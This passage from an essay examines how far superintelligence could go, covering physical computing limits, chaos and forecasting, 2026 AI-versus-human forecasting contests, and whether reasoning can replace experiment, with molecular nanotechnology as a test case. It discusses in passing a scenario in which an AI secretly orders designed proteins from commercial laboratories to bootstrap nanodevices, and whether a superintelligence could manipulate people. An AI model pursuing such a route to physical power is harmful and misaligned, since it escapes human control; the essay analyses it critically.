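Any superintelligence has to run on hardware, and physics limits how fast, compact and energy-efficient that hardware can be. Genewein and colleagues list four limits. The table compares their standard values with rough figures for present machines.

| Limit | What it restricts | Value | Present machines | Room left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of light | How fast information travels | 300,000 km per second | About 200,000 km per second in ordinary optical fibre | A factor of 1.5 |
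| Landauer's bound | The least energy needed to erase one bit | 2.9 × 10^−21 joules at room temperature | Perhaps 10^−16 joules when a logic gate switches | A factor of tens of thousands |
| Bremermann's limit | How many bits a kilogram of matter can process per second | 1.4 × 10^50 | About 10^16 | A factor of about 10^34 |
| Bekenstein bound | How many bits fit in a 1 kg ball with a radius of 10 cm | 2.6 × 10^42 | About 10^16 in a kilogram of solid-state drives | A factor of about 10^26 |

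Landauer's bound, the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information, is kT ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10^−23 joules per kelvin) and T is the temperature, about 300 kelvin in a warm room. The H100, an AI chip that Nvidia launched in 2022, does about 10^15 low-precision operations per second on 700 watts, so each operation uses about 7 × 10^−13 joules, enough to erase about 240 million bits at the bound. A single operation switches thousands of gates, so most of that gap is not waste. The bound applies only to erasing information, so a computer that kept enough information to undo every step could in principle go below it.

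Bremermann's limit is the energy in a piece of matter, mc², divided by Planck's constant. Nobody expects to get near it, because a computer that did would have to use its entire mass as energy and would be more like an explosion than a chip. Genewein and colleagues estimate that computing per dollar grows about 1.5-fold each year. If computing per kilogram improved at the same rate, it would reach Bremermann's limit in about 190 years. Hardware would approach Landauer's bound much sooner, in about 26 years.

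The human brain is also far from these limits. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book on AI risk, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares transistors that switch billions of times a second with neurons that fire at most about a hundred times. Even if reproducing one neural spike took a thousand transistor operations in a row, a machine could think 10,000 times faster than a person. This argument is about what hardware allows, not whether anyone knows the right program to run.

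Light speed is the limit that fast minds would notice first, since signals in optical fibre already travel at about two-thirds of it. A message takes about a tenth of a second to reach the far side of the Earth by cable, which would feel like 17 minutes to a mind running 10,000 times faster than a human one. A superintelligence spread over the planet might therefore work more like a group of thinkers exchanging slow messages than like a single thinker.

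So physics leaves ample room for the ability reading. It gives much less support to the technology reading, because these limits concern bits, joules and seconds, and few inventions are held back by any of those. Ageing is an example. A human body has roughly 37 trillion cells, and erasing a billion bits for each of them would take about 110 joules at Landauer's bound, roughly the heat a resting adult gives off in a second. The bound comes nowhere near ruling out a treatment that manages every cell individually, but it gives no reason to think that such a treatment exists. That depends on what goes wrong in old cells and whether it can be fixed without causing cancer or other damage.

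Genewein and colleagues also say that it is hard to tell from their whole list of limits whether a superintelligence could cure ageing, simulate a complete human brain or restore the pre-industrial climate. The list includes the time that experiments and construction take, which matters more for most inventions than Bremermann's limit does.

### Problems that more computing does not solve

Some problems grow so quickly that even a computer at the physical limits could not solve them by brute force. In the satisfiability problem, the task is to find out whether any combination of true and false values for the variables in a logical formula makes the formula true. A formula with n variables has 2^n combinations, which is about 2 × 10^90 for 300 variables. Even if a computer with the mass of the Earth, working at Bremermann's limit, could check a combination with every bit it processed, it would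 need about 80 million years to try them all, and each extra variable would double the time.

No mind has to try them all, however. Engineers routinely solve satisfiability problems with far more than 300 variables, because formulas from real designs have structure that a good program can exploit. Genewein and colleagues note that limits from complexity theory often describe only the worst case, and that a good approximate answer can take much less computation. A delivery company, for example, can save a lot of fuel without knowing the shortest possible route.

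Many supposed limits of this kind are also conjectures, which a proof can overturn. The Exponential Time Hypothesis was the conjecture that the time needed to solve satisfiability must grow exponentially in the worst case. *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (Cook, 2026) explains the hypothesis for general readers. In October 2026 OpenAI published a refutation by one of its models, which gives a method whose running time grows more slowly than exponentially. OpenAI also published a version of the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. Researchers had used the hypothesis to argue that many other problems were hard, and a refutation removes the premise of those arguments.

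In practice, the refutation has not made any problem easier to solve. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the new method is an exhaustive search, and saves no time, until a formula has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses. The observable universe contains about 2^266 atoms. Popular AI (2026) points out in *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* that the refutation also does not establish that P equals NP, which would mean that every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve, at least by the generous standards of the theory. This episode shows how an AI can produce an extraordinary intellectual result that makes no difference to any machine anyone could build.

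The limits of logic are firmer because they are theorems. They include Turing's result on programs that never stop and Kurt Gödel's proof that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. These limits apply in full to both a pocket calculator and a superintelligence, so it makes no sense to ask how far present machines are from them. But they apply to general methods, which engineers rarely need. A programmer can often prove that a particular program, such as the one controlling an aircraft's flaps, will finish its work.

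### Chaos and the forecast horizon

Genewein and colleagues also list ignorance. Nobody knows the present state of the world completely, and every measurement has limited precision. Often this hardly matters. An astronomer who is slightly wrong about Jupiter's position tonight will be only slightly wrong about its position next year. But in a chaotic system, a small error grows exponentially until it makes the forecast useless.

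If the error grows by a factor of e^(λt) after time t, the forecast remains useful until the error reaches the largest size the user can tolerate. Solving for that time gives the forecast horizon:

T ≈ (1/λ) × ln(tolerance ÷ initial error)

Here λ, the Lyapunov exponent, measures how quickly errors grow. Suppose errors in a weather forecast double every two days, so λ is ln 2 ÷ 2, or about 0.35 per day. If the initial error is 1/32 of the tolerance, it reaches the tolerance after five doublings, so the forecast stays within tolerance for ten days. Measurements a thousand times more accurate would add ln 1,000 ÷ 0.35, or about twenty days, and measurements a million times more accurate would add about forty.

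A forecast for a year ahead would need an initial error about 10^55 times smaller than the tolerance. Predicting a storm's position to within a kilometre would require measurements accurate to 10^−52 metres, and an atom is about 10^−10 metres across. The real atmosphere is even harder to predict, because small disturbances grow faster than large ones. A more intelligent forecaster could reduce the initial error by building better instruments and models, but this would not change λ, the rate at which errors grow, because it is a property of the weather.

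Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, show that chaos limits some abilities even for a mind with unlimited thinking power. After about ten days, they write, detailed weather simulations do worse than guesses based on the historical climate of the place. Better instruments and approximations could reduce some of the uncertainty, but quantum mechanics sets a minimum at the scale of atoms, and chaos can magnify that to a visible size surprisingly quickly.

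Heninger and Johnson are more tentative about people. Single neurons and small networks of them can behave chaotically, but nobody knows how far this makes a whole brain unpredictable. They think some important aspects of human behaviour are probably unpredictable in principle, which would make people harder for a superintelligence to manipulate. It could also make emulating a brain on an ordinary computer "wildly more difficult – or perhaps even impossible". If a neuron's chaos depends on its proteins, a simulation has to include the proteins, and if the proteins' chaos depends on their atoms, it has to include the atoms too. Uploading, which Bostrom listed among the likely results of superintelligence, may therefore be like the warp drive, a technology that nobody yet knows to be possible or impossible.

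Heninger and Johnson also concede that a good deal can still be predicted despite chaos. Weather forecasts for the next few days have improved steadily. In simpler chaotic systems, the statistics remain predictable even when individual events do not, so a forecaster who cannot say whether it will rain on a given day next June may still know how often it rains in June. A superintelligence could predict such statistics better than people do and find patterns they have missed. In more complicated systems, the statistics drift unpredictably, but some regularities survive, such as the way energy is spread among the large and small swirls of a turbulent fluid.

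Chaos limits prediction more than it limits engineering. An autopilot can't predict every gust of wind, but it corrects for each one as it comes. Engineers mostly avoid chaos by choosing designs in which small errors stay small, which is why they can build a bridge without forecasting the traffic. Chaos would be a real problem for a device that worked only if someone could predict a chaotic system months ahead, but few of the technologies people expect from superintelligence are of that kind.

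### Whether people are already near the best possible

Chaos is one reason a superintelligence may have little room to outperform people at a task. It has no room to do better at noughts and crosses, which is too easy, or at predicting the weather on a particular day next year, which chaos makes so hard that every mind fails equally. A bolder claim is that people are already close to the best possible performance at most of what matters.

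The AI researcher François Chollet conjectured something like this in posts of March 2026, which the economist Noah Smith quotes on his blog Noahpinion. Chollet describes intelligence as a conversion ratio, roughly how efficiently a mind turns experience into skill. He thinks this ratio has a maximum, so intelligence cannot keep rising forever. He compares raising it to "making the ball rounder", which hardly matters once the ball is nearly round. He accepts that clever people are not quite at the optimum and that machines have other advantages, such as speed and perfect memory, but he thinks people can get most of these advantages from external tools.

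There does seem to be a maximum. No learner can extract more information from data than the data contain, and the theory behind AIXI describes a learner that makes the best possible use of them on average. It is harder to tell how close people are to that maximum, and Chollet's picture of a ball doesn't show it. By July 2026 an AI had disproved the Jacobian conjecture, a problem in algebra that human mathematicians had failed to settle for 87 years. Those mathematicians had paper, computers and one another, so in that case tools and teamwork had not been enough for people to match the AI.

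Smith partly agrees with Chollet, suggesting that people may be close to the best possible at a few things, such as finding patterns in sparse data and putting them into words. An AI may become better at mathematics than the mathematician Terence Tao but never be much better than a thoughtful person at deciding where to have lunch. But Smith doubts that groups of people with ordinary tools could match everything a machine does. People have to simplify an idea before they can pass it on, whereas a computer can work with a pattern too diffuse for anyone to put into words. Human language may be such a pattern, since decades of looking for simple rules achieved little and language models then learned to write fluently. Smith calls these patterns "cloud laws" and wonders whether turbulence or plasma might obey them too.

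Even if Chollet is right about the conversion ratio, superintelligence in Bostrom's sense remains possible. Bostrom defines it by how well a system performs, and speed, memory and the number of copies all contribute to performance. A million copies of a mind that learns from evidence no better than an expert could still do in a week what would take the expert several lifetimes.

### Irreducible error

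Narayanan and Kapoor, computer scientists who argue that AI is a "normal technology", make the more testable prediction that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the people work in teams and have simple automated tools. They write that relatively few real-world tasks resemble chess, where machines far outperform people. They expect many other tasks to have a high "irreducible error", which no forecaster could avoid because the events are partly random, and they think people are already close to that limit.

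Irreducible error can hide a difference in forecasting skill, as the Brier score, a standard measure of forecast accuracy, shows. For a yes-or-no question, the score adds up the squared errors on the two possible answers. Zero is perfect, 2 is the worst possible, and a forecaster who always says 50% gets 0.5. If an event has a 70% chance of happening and nothing anyone could find out would change that, the best possible forecast is 70%, which scores 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42 on average. A forecast of 60% averages 0.44. The difference is only 0.02, so it would take a great many questions to tell the two forecasters apart.

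However, the amount of irreducible error depends on what a forecaster can find out. In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016), a review of research on human expertise, Kaj Sotala accepts that prediction has limits but argues that people are not necessarily near them. The weather stayed just as random, but forecasting went from mostly guesswork to a field with genuine experts only after meteorologists had a theory and the data to use it.

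Sotala's main evidence is the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting contest that the psychologist Philip Tetlock helped run. In its first year the best participants, known as superforecasters, had a Brier score of 0.25, compared with 0.37 for the others. They were also more accurate about events 300 days away than the others were about events 100 days away. On most questions they had no special knowledge of the subject, and at least some of them spent only a few hours a day on their forecasts. They differed from the others largely in considering more ways an event might or might not happen. According to research that Sotala cites, an unaided person can mentally simulate only about three causes and six steps at a time, while a computer model can handle thousands. Sotala concludes that a machine could forecast much better than humans can.

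The contest shows that ordinary forecasters were some way from the limit, but it is weaker evidence about the superforecasters. By the end of the second year their score was 0.07, so perfect foresight would have improved it by only 0.07 on those questions, less than the 0.12 gap between them and the other forecasters a year earlier. Scores from different years are hard to compare, because the questions may have become easier. Sotala also reports the case for a low limit. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein pointed out that Hitler, Stalin and Mao each began as a fertilised egg that could as easily have been female, which would surely have changed the twentieth century in ways nobody could have predicted.

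### The forecasting contests of 2026

By 2026 AI systems were good enough at forecasting to test these views. The forecasting site Metaculus regularly compares professional forecasters with bots, which are AI systems that make their own forecasts. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question in the summer round. If the two teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 94% of the time.

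The bots trailed by 11.3 points in the third quarter of 2024 and by 20 in the second quarter of 2025, but by only 1.25 in spring 2026. Among individuals, people kept a clearer lead, since four of the ten professionals beat every bot. But professionals held six of the top ten places, down from nine the season before.

AI systems also rose in the rankings of the Metaculus Cup, which is open to people and machines. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, people took the first two places in the spring contest and an AI came third, though there were about fifty questions and luck plays a large part. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (De Neufville, 2026) shows a bot leading the summer contest on 20 August with 661 points, against 621 for the best human, and AI systems in five of the top ten places. De Neufville, who works with one of the AI forecasting companies, had written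 a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best people. When the summer contest ended in September, AI systems took the top two places, and AFP reported that no AI had won it before.

Other evidence suggests that AI and superforecasters are roughly equal. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported a near-tie on the institute's own benchmark. *Not So Fast*, a reply from Good Judgment, which employs superforecasters, disputed this. The company had not found AI to be as good as superforecasters in its work for clients. It admitted that the sample was small, and it has an obvious interest in the answer. It also noted that Metaculus asks only short-term questions.

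These results show that machines can match good human forecasters. Narayanan and Kapoor had predicted only that machines would not meaningfully surpass them, and by December 2026 that prediction still stood. A narrow win in one contest of about fifty questions is not enough to overturn it, especially when the professionals were very slightly ahead in another. In mid-2025 the professionals beat the bots by 20 points. If the bots ever led by that much season after season, it would count against the prediction, because it would show that people had not been near the limit of forecasting accuracy.

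A tie could mean that people and bots have reached a common limit, or that the bots are in the process of overtaking people. The bots' improvement between spring and summer was too small to distinguish from chance, which fits the idea of a limit, but two seasons are weak evidence of a plateau. Jutarnji list's *Stižu superprognostičari* (2026), a Croatian version of an article in The Economist, identifies the key question as whether there are limits to prediction that neither people nor AI can cross.

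One hint comes from ForecastBench, where entrants can see the current prediction-market price for some questions. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found that 442 entrants did worse than if they had copied the price, and that none reliably did better. The two that came closest were a bot and the median forecast of the superforecasters. The price may already have contained nearly everything anyone could know, or the best forecasters, human and machine, may have been relying on it. Similarly, when Metaculus gave bots running the same language model different web search tools, their scores differed by no more than chance would explain. Either better searching doesn't help much, or all the tools were finding the same news.

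Other kinds of prediction may have more room for improvement than geopolitics. Roberts (2026), in *I tested an AI startup that claimed it could beat Wall Street*, compared an AI company's forecasts of quarterly earnings with those of Wall Street analysts, and the AI won 40 of 50 comparisons. If each comparison were a fair coin toss, the AI would do that well about once in 84,000 tries. But analysts' estimates tend to be too low, because companies like to set targets they can beat, and a forecaster who added a little to every estimate would probably win most of the time. The result suggests that the analysts' forecasts could be improved, but it doesn't show that the AI was far beyond what a person could do with the same information and no reason to please anyone.

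If forecasting elections does have a low ceiling, a superintelligence would not far surpass people at it, and the task would be one of the exceptions that "virtually all" allows. Either way, inventors mostly need conditional forecasts, which predict what will happen if they change something, such as the dose of a drug or the shape of a magnet. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) lists these among the kinds of forecast on which AI has yet to prove itself. They are also harder to score, because a forecast can't be checked unless someone makes the change.

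## How far reasoning can replace experiment

A device may be physically possible even if nobody knows how to make it. Finding a design that works usually takes trial and error, and people disagree about how much of that a superintelligence could skip. The boldest claim is that it could do one-shot design, which means designing a device that works the first time somebody builds it. People already do this in some fields, such as circuit board design, where a new board often works the first time. Drug companies, however, expect most of the candidates they test in patients to fail.

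### The loop of invention

Most inventions come from a loop in which an inventor forms a hypothesis about how something works, designs and builds a device that relies on it, measures what the device does, and revises the hypothesis or the design. In 1901, for example, the Wright brothers' new glider produced only about a third of the lift they had calculated. They built a wind tunnel, tested some 200 small wings, and found that a figure engineers had used for more than a century to calculate air pressure was much too high.

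Forming hypotheses, designing and revising are all thinking, so more intelligence shortens them directly. It does less for construction and measurement, because even a brilliant inventor has to wait for the glue to dry. The time an invention takes is roughly:

total time = number of rounds × (thinking + building + measuring)

Suppose an invention takes 100 trials, each taking a week of thinking and a week in the workshop, for a total of 200 weeks. An inventor who thought instantly would still need 100 weeks. An inventor who thought at normal speed but needed only ten trials, because each was better chosen, would take 20 weeks. Once thinking is fast, the number of trials matters most, and the dispute is largely about how low that number can go.

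The steps can also overlap. Elsewhere on The Technium, Kelly writes that in most science, researchers collect the results of one experiment before they design the next. He expects more "adaptive" experiments, in which researchers analyse results as they arrive and change the experiment while it runs. An AI could gain more from this than people do, because it could redesign a test between readings.

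### What data leave undecided

Thinking alone can't reduce the number of rounds to zero if the existing data fit more than one hypothesis. Bayes's rule, the standard formula for learning from evidence, shows why. For two hypotheses, A and B:

P(A given data) ÷ P(B given data) = [P(A) ÷ P(B)] × [P(data given A) ÷ P(data given B)]

P(A) and P(B) are the probabilities of the hypotheses before seeing the data, and the last ratio compares how strongly each one predicted the data. If both predicted the data equally well, that ratio is 1 and the odds between them stay the same. A better reasoner can think of more hypotheses and work out their predictions more precisely, which may reveal a difference that others missed. But if the predictions don't differ, somebody has to collect new data to tell the hypotheses apart. An AI that has chatted with a man for a week might infer his age and native language,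 but it could only guess the name of his first cat, especially if a stranger chose it.

But a small amount of the right information can rule out many possibilities. The answer to a yes-or-no question eliminates, on average, at most half of the remaining probability, so 20 ideal questions can identify one possibility from about a million.

### The falling apple

Yudkowsky's short story *That Alien Message* (2008) argues that people come nowhere near this limit. In the story, stars across the sky begin to brighten and dim, one each second, in a pattern aimed at Earth. Humanity, whose average IQ is 140, receives about 4.2 million bits in seven weeks and further messages at ten-year intervals. The bits turn out to be frames of a video from a universe with five dimensions of space. By the fifth frame, physicists can predict almost exactly what they will see.

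Yudkowsky concluded from this that even Einstein used only a tiny part of the evidence available to him. He wrote that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would have general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, "under direct consideration" by the third frame. He added that it might arrive at the theory from the first frame if it could also see how a blade of grass bends.

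He probably chose the third frame because it is the first that can show acceleration. Two frames give one distance travelled, and three give two distances to compare. At 30 frames a second, an apple falls about 1.1 centimetres further between the second and third frames than between the first and second. Supporters on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI, also argued that if a theory of physics fits in a kilobyte, about 8,000 bits of relevant evidence should be enough to pick it out. A single picture, they added, can contain millions of bits.

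A computational physicist who writes as titotal replied in 2023 that most of those bits are not relevant. A 400-megapixel photograph taken with the lens cap on, for example, contains plenty of data but no information about the room. A few frames could reveal that objects exist, have three dimensions and accelerate, but the returns fall quickly after that, and the twenty-first frame of a falling apple adds almost nothing to the first twenty.

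In titotal's view, the frames would even be evidence against Newton's theory that all masses attract one another, since two apples falling side by side do not visibly move together. Two 100-gram apples half a metre apart attract each other with a force of about 3 × 10^−12 newtons, which would move each by about a nanometre in ten seconds. A light breeze pushes on an apple several billion times harder. To measure this kind of force in 1798, Henry Cavendish needed specially built equipment, with 160-kilogram balls and a case to keep out draughts.

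Several other explanations would fit the video equally well. The camera might be on an accelerating spaceship, or the ground might pull on everything equally. Newton's explanation requires an object outside the picture that is more than 10^25 times heavier than the apple, and a reasoner that prefers simple explanations would be slow to assume one. General relativity would be even harder to single out. Its classic successes were explaining a discrepancy of about a hundredth of a degree per century in Mercury's orbit and predicting a tiny bending of starlight near the Sun. titotal also revealed that the post's pictures of an apple and some grass were computer graphics, so anyone who had derived a law of gravity from them would have been wrong about where the pictures came from.

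Defenders replied that a real photograph shows much more than a falling object, including shadows, colours and reflections that give evidence about light. That evidence might take a very good reasoner some way towards special relativity, Einstein's earlier theory of space and time. The spaceship is also an awkward example for titotal, because Einstein's route to general relativity began in 1907 with the thought that gravity and acceleration feel the same inside a closed box.

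Yudkowsky's literal claim, that general relativity would be on the list of candidates, holds up fairly well for a sufficiently powerful reasoner. The stronger claim that titotal was attacking, that the reasoner would have good grounds to believe general relativity, does not hold up. Engineers need good grounds to believe a particular law, because they can't work out how thick to make a beam from a list of a thousand possible laws.

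Yudkowsky's standard of comparison is a reasoner that considers every computable hypothesis, as AIXI does, and no real machine can do that. *Minds that make optimal use of small amounts of sensory data*, a LessWrong discussion, tried to connect the argument to real machines. One participant pointed to Adam, a robot that studied yeast genes, and to a Cornell program that found laws of motion in recordings of simple mechanical systems. If machines could already do simple science far faster than people, the participant reasoned, a superintelligence was more likely to manage difficult science. But Adam ran its own laboratory experiments, so it is better evidence that machines can automate the cycle of hypothesis and experiment than that they can skip parts of it.

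An AI that can read the internet has less need of the webcam. titotal later noted that such an AI could look up general relativity and every other law of physics that matters in daily life. The story's humans do much the same after discovering that their universe is a simulation on the aliens' computer. They read the aliens' physics papers and have the aliens' laboratories make things for them. By then they have been thinking for half a billion years, which is three days to the aliens.

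### "Thinkism"

In *Thinkism*, a 2008 essay in The Technium, Kelly objected that knowing the laws of physics is a long way from knowing how to cure a disease. He used "thinkism" to mean the belief that thinking cleverly enough about a problem is all it takes to solve it. He imagined an AI smarter than any human appearing on 12 February 2045, Kurzweil's 97th birthday, and predicted that "not much" would happen the next day.

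Kelly called the expectation of instant progress "a confusion between intelligence and work". He argued that no intelligence could find out how cells age just by reading and thinking about all the existing literature, because it doesn't contain enough of the right data. He also claimed that physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. This is too strong, because physicists still find new results in old collider data, though a smarter physicist would eventually run out of old data too. Kelly accepted that a superhuman AI would speed science up and ask questions no person would think of, but he rejected the idea that its discoveries would come within a day or a year.

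The reply, *Think Twice* (2013), begins with inventions that came surprisingly late. Ancient Egyptians, Greeks and Romans had the materials for a hot-air balloon, but the first historic flight was in 1783. Craftsmen were making lenses at least 2,700 years ago, but nobody saw a cell through a microscope until the seventeenth century. According to *Think Twice*, everything needed was already available in such cases, but nobody had combined it.

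These examples are evidence that people miss good hypotheses, but weaker evidence that a genius could have skipped the trials. The Montgolfier brothers, who built the 1783 balloon, began with small models and sent up a sheep, a duck and a cockerel before any people. Hindsight also makes it easier to see which pieces fit together.

*Think Twice* also cites a portrait of Napoleon, only six pixels by seven (about 168 bits), that half the people in a study recognised. This shows how little new information a mind may need when it already knows a lot. Someone who knows 5,000 faces needs only about 12 bits to pick out one of them. But a person who had never seen Napoleon could not have worked out his face from any number of pictures of other people. Similarly, an AI that has read the scientific literature may need little new data when its problem resembles earlier ones, but with a truly new kind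 of machine it is more like the person who has never seen Napoleon.

*Think Twice* also lists ways to get more from experiments: make them faster, smaller and more efficient, run many at once, and do the most useful ones first. It describes a robotic system that tests 1,536 chemicals at a time, and suggests that a higher intelligence might learn from ten experiments what a lesser one would need a thousand to learn.

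A simple puzzle shows that reasoning can reduce the number of tests needed about a hundredfold. Suppose exactly one of a thousand bottles is contaminated, and a laboratory has a test that never fails. Testing the bottles one at a time could take 999 tests. If the laboratory instead mixes samples from half the bottles and tests the mixture, it learns which half contains the bad one. Ten such tests are enough, because each halves the number of remaining bottles and 2^10 is 1,024. The laboratory can also run all ten tests at once by numbering the bottles in binary and making one mixture for each digit, using the bottles that have a 1 in that position. Both methods depend on knowing in advance that exactly one bottle is bad and that the test is reliable. In an unfamiliar field, finding out facts like these may be most of the work.

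A short FAQ answer, *Wouldn't a superintelligence be slowed down*, adds that a fast thinker could survey many possible technologies and pick the one that needs the least experiment. The argument is strong when the goal is broad, such as making money or producing cheap energy, because there may be many ways to reach it. *Think Twice* applies it even to ageing, since repairing damage faster than it builds up might not require a complete understanding of the cell. The argument is weaker when the goal itself includes a measurement, such as showing that a drug is safe in people.

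Kelly's argument against instant results holds even for a very powerful intelligence, because it depends on missing data rather than human stupidity. *Think Twice* makes a good case that even a modestly superhuman system would need fewer experiments than people do. Both can be right, and the number of experiments still needed probably varies enormously between fields.

### Where simulation stops working

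If a computer could simulate a device perfectly, an AI could run the whole loop in simulation. Physicists already know the equations for ordinary matter, but solving them exactly takes too much computation and memory. Describing a quantum system means giving a number for every possible combination of its electrons' positions. One sodium atom and one chlorine atom, the smallest unit of table salt, have 28 electrons between them and therefore 84 coordinates, three for each electron. If a computer divides each coordinate into just ten points, it has to store 10^84 numbers, about 10,000 times the number of atoms in the observable universe.

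Physicists therefore use approximations, which make the calculation feasible but less accurate. The computing time for one common approximation grows with the cube of the number of electrons, and for a more accurate one it grows with the fourth power. The table shows the resulting running times on a hypothetical 128-core computer.

| Electrons | Cheaper method | More accurate method |
|---|---|---|
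| 100 | 1 minute | 1 hour 40 minutes |
| 1,000 | 17 hours | 2 years |
| 10,000 | 2 years | 19,000 years |

With the more accurate method, a computer a million times faster could handle only about 32 times as many electrons in the same time. In a comparison published in 2006, even this method was off by 8% for an important electrical property of diamond and by 11% for the same property of zinc oxide, and the faster method was often off by a factor of two or more. Machine learning has since produced faster and sometimes better approximations, and nobody knows how much more a superintelligence could improve them.

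Approximate simulations can still greatly reduce the number of experiments, and neither side disputes this. A team looking for a new material can simulate thousands of candidates roughly, discard most of them, simulate the rest more carefully, and make only the last few in the laboratory. An AI could also check a quick method against a slower, more accurate one, or against published measurements.

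Simulations are harder to trust when a design is unlike anything in the published data, because every approximation leaves something out and a simulation cannot by itself show that the omission was unimportant. In surface chemistry, for example, methods that use little compute can miss the way atoms on a crystal's surface rearrange themselves, which changes what will stick to it. Chaos also limits prediction in some systems, but designers can often avoid it. Impurities in a particular sample are harder to avoid, because designers cannot work out from equations which ones are present.

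### Molecular nanotechnology as a test case

The longest-running version of this dispute is about molecular assemblers. Chemists normally mix ingredients and let the molecules collide at random. Drexler proposed machines that would position reactive molecules precisely to control which bonds formed where. A tiny factory of such machines might make many products, including more factories.

Smalley, a Nobel laureate, attacked the idea in *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots* (Scientific American, 2001). On how soon such robots would arrive, the article's introduction reads, "The simple answer is never". *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a book by supporters of the technology, quotes him as saying that self-replicating mechanical nanobots are "simply not possible in our world". Drexler published an open letter in 2003 on the website of the Foresight Institute, the nanotechnology organisation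 he co-founded. He called Smalley's "fingers" a straw man, arguing that assemblers would position whole molecules, as enzymes and ribosomes do.

Drexler and Smalley continued the argument that December in Chemical & Engineering News. The Foresight Institute afterwards announced that Smalley had conceded assemblers could use something like enzymes or ribosomes. But Smalley had also pointed out that working in water would limit what such tools could make. The New Atlantis (2004) judged that nobody had sustained a scientific case against Drexler.

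That is a fair point against Smalley's "never", but failing to prove something impossible does not show that anyone can do it. *Grey goo is unlikely*, a later post, avoids Smalley's mistake by listing specific ways nanobots might outdo living cells and looking for the problem with each. For example, a nanobot that depended on rare materials would struggle to multiply, and even algae and bacteria often run short of iron.

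Kelly quotes a version of Yudkowsky's nanotechnology scenario in which an AI learns to design artificial proteins in a few hours, orders some from commercial laboratories, and within days has a primitive nanodevice that can build better ones. This plan includes very few rounds of design and testing, and it assumes that the first device works.

*Diamondoid bacteria nanobots* (titotal, 2023) describes the Nanofactory Collaboration, a group that began in the early 2000s and planned to have commercial nanofactories by 2030. Its members published careful theoretical work, much of it about a tool for placing a pair of carbon atoms on a diamond surface. In one simulation, the best version of the tool failed four times out of five because the atoms tended to come away with it. In a later, more advanced simulation, it succeeded every time. Nobody could be sure which simulation was right without an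 experiment.

The group had only one experimental team, led by the physicist Philip Moriarty at the University of Nottingham. He told titotal that his team spent ten months on diamond and got only a few blurred images of its surface. Diamond is so hard that touching it damaged the microscope's tip, and the researchers had to move the tip to a piece of metal, repair it and start again. They never placed a carbon atom on diamond, but they later moved to silicon and built a tiny mechanical switch there.

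A superintelligence might well have done better. When the project began in 2008, no published image of a diamond surface from the kind of microscope the team needed was sharp enough for this work. An AI that had read everything could have noticed this and started with silicon, saving ten months. But it could not have learned from reading how the tip would behave in an experiment that nobody had tried.

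titotal guessed that nanofactories of this kind were at least 60 years away at the rate of research in 2023, if they ever came. Forecasts in this field have a poor record, and in the 1990s Drexler had suggested 2015 and Yudkowsky 2010. But titotal's estimate explicitly assumes no intelligence explosion, so it is evidence about human researchers with some help from AI. Critics in the comments made this point and complained that the difficulties people had run into say little about a mind far beyond theirs. Another commenter answered that those difficulties are the only solid evidence anyone has. As titotal pointed out, an AI can play 100,000 games of Go in a minute to find out what works, but a laboratory has to order parts, prepare samples and work out what went wrong last time.

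### One-shot design

*Making Nanobots isn't a one-shot process, even for an artificial superintelligence* argues that more intelligence reduces the need for data but cannot eliminate it. A circuit board can work the first time because its designer uses chips that other people have tested exhaustively. No such tested parts exist for nanomachines. Data from unrelated experiments wouldn't make up for this, because the facts the AI needed would be specific to nanomachines. According to the post, an AI might eventually succeed, but people could perhaps delay it by years if they wanted to.

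Other engineering successes fit this pattern. In 2012 NASA lowered the Curiosity rover onto Mars on cables from a hovering rocket stage, a method nobody could fully test on Earth. The landing worked the first time, but NASA had already tested the components and knew a good deal about the Martian atmosphere from earlier missions.

Yudkowsky replied in the comments that critics had made the same kind of argument in 2008, when they told him that even a superintelligence could not predict how a protein would fold. He had thought this was the hardest step toward nanotechnology. AlphaFold 2, which was far from superintelligent, later did it for a great many natural proteins. This example is a good reason to distrust confident claims that a problem is too hard for any machine.

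However, AlphaFold learned from about 170,000 protein structures that researchers had determined by experiment over half a century. Its success shows that old experiments can replace new ones when there are enough of them, but nobody has collected comparable data for nanomachines. Predicting a protein's shape is also easier than predicting everything it will do among other molecules.

Drexler, quoted by another commenter, makes a better argument for one-shot design. He pointed out that engineers built bridges long before they could calculate the stresses in them. Aircraft wings stay on despite imperfect knowledge of metal fatigue because designers make them stronger than the calculations require. A pipe delivers water reliably although nobody can predict the turbulence inside it. So an AI could manage without predicting everything, by looking for designs that would work regardless of what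 it did not know.

The original poster replied that people found such robust designs by experiment, as they did with the transistor. That is true of most of them, though an AI with enough published knowledge might find some by reasoning.

Suppose a device must work on the first try, and it has 50 untested features. If the designer is 95% sure of each, and the features succeed or fail independently, the chance that they all work is 0.95^50, or about 8%. If the designer is 99.9% sure of each, the chance rises to about 95%. Defenders of Yudkowsky's view stress that people make many reasoning errors and so depend heavily on feedback, while a superintelligence might make very few. But better reasoning would not prevent errors that come from facts nobody has measured.

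The AI could also submit many designs at once. If each of 50 designs had an 8% chance of working, at least one would work about 98% of the time. This again assumes that the designs succeed or fail independently. If all 50 relied on the same wrong belief about how a molecule behaves, all 50 would fail. That is why the post's author doubted that even 10,000 parallel attempts would be enough without a chance to learn from the failures.

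### A billion years to think

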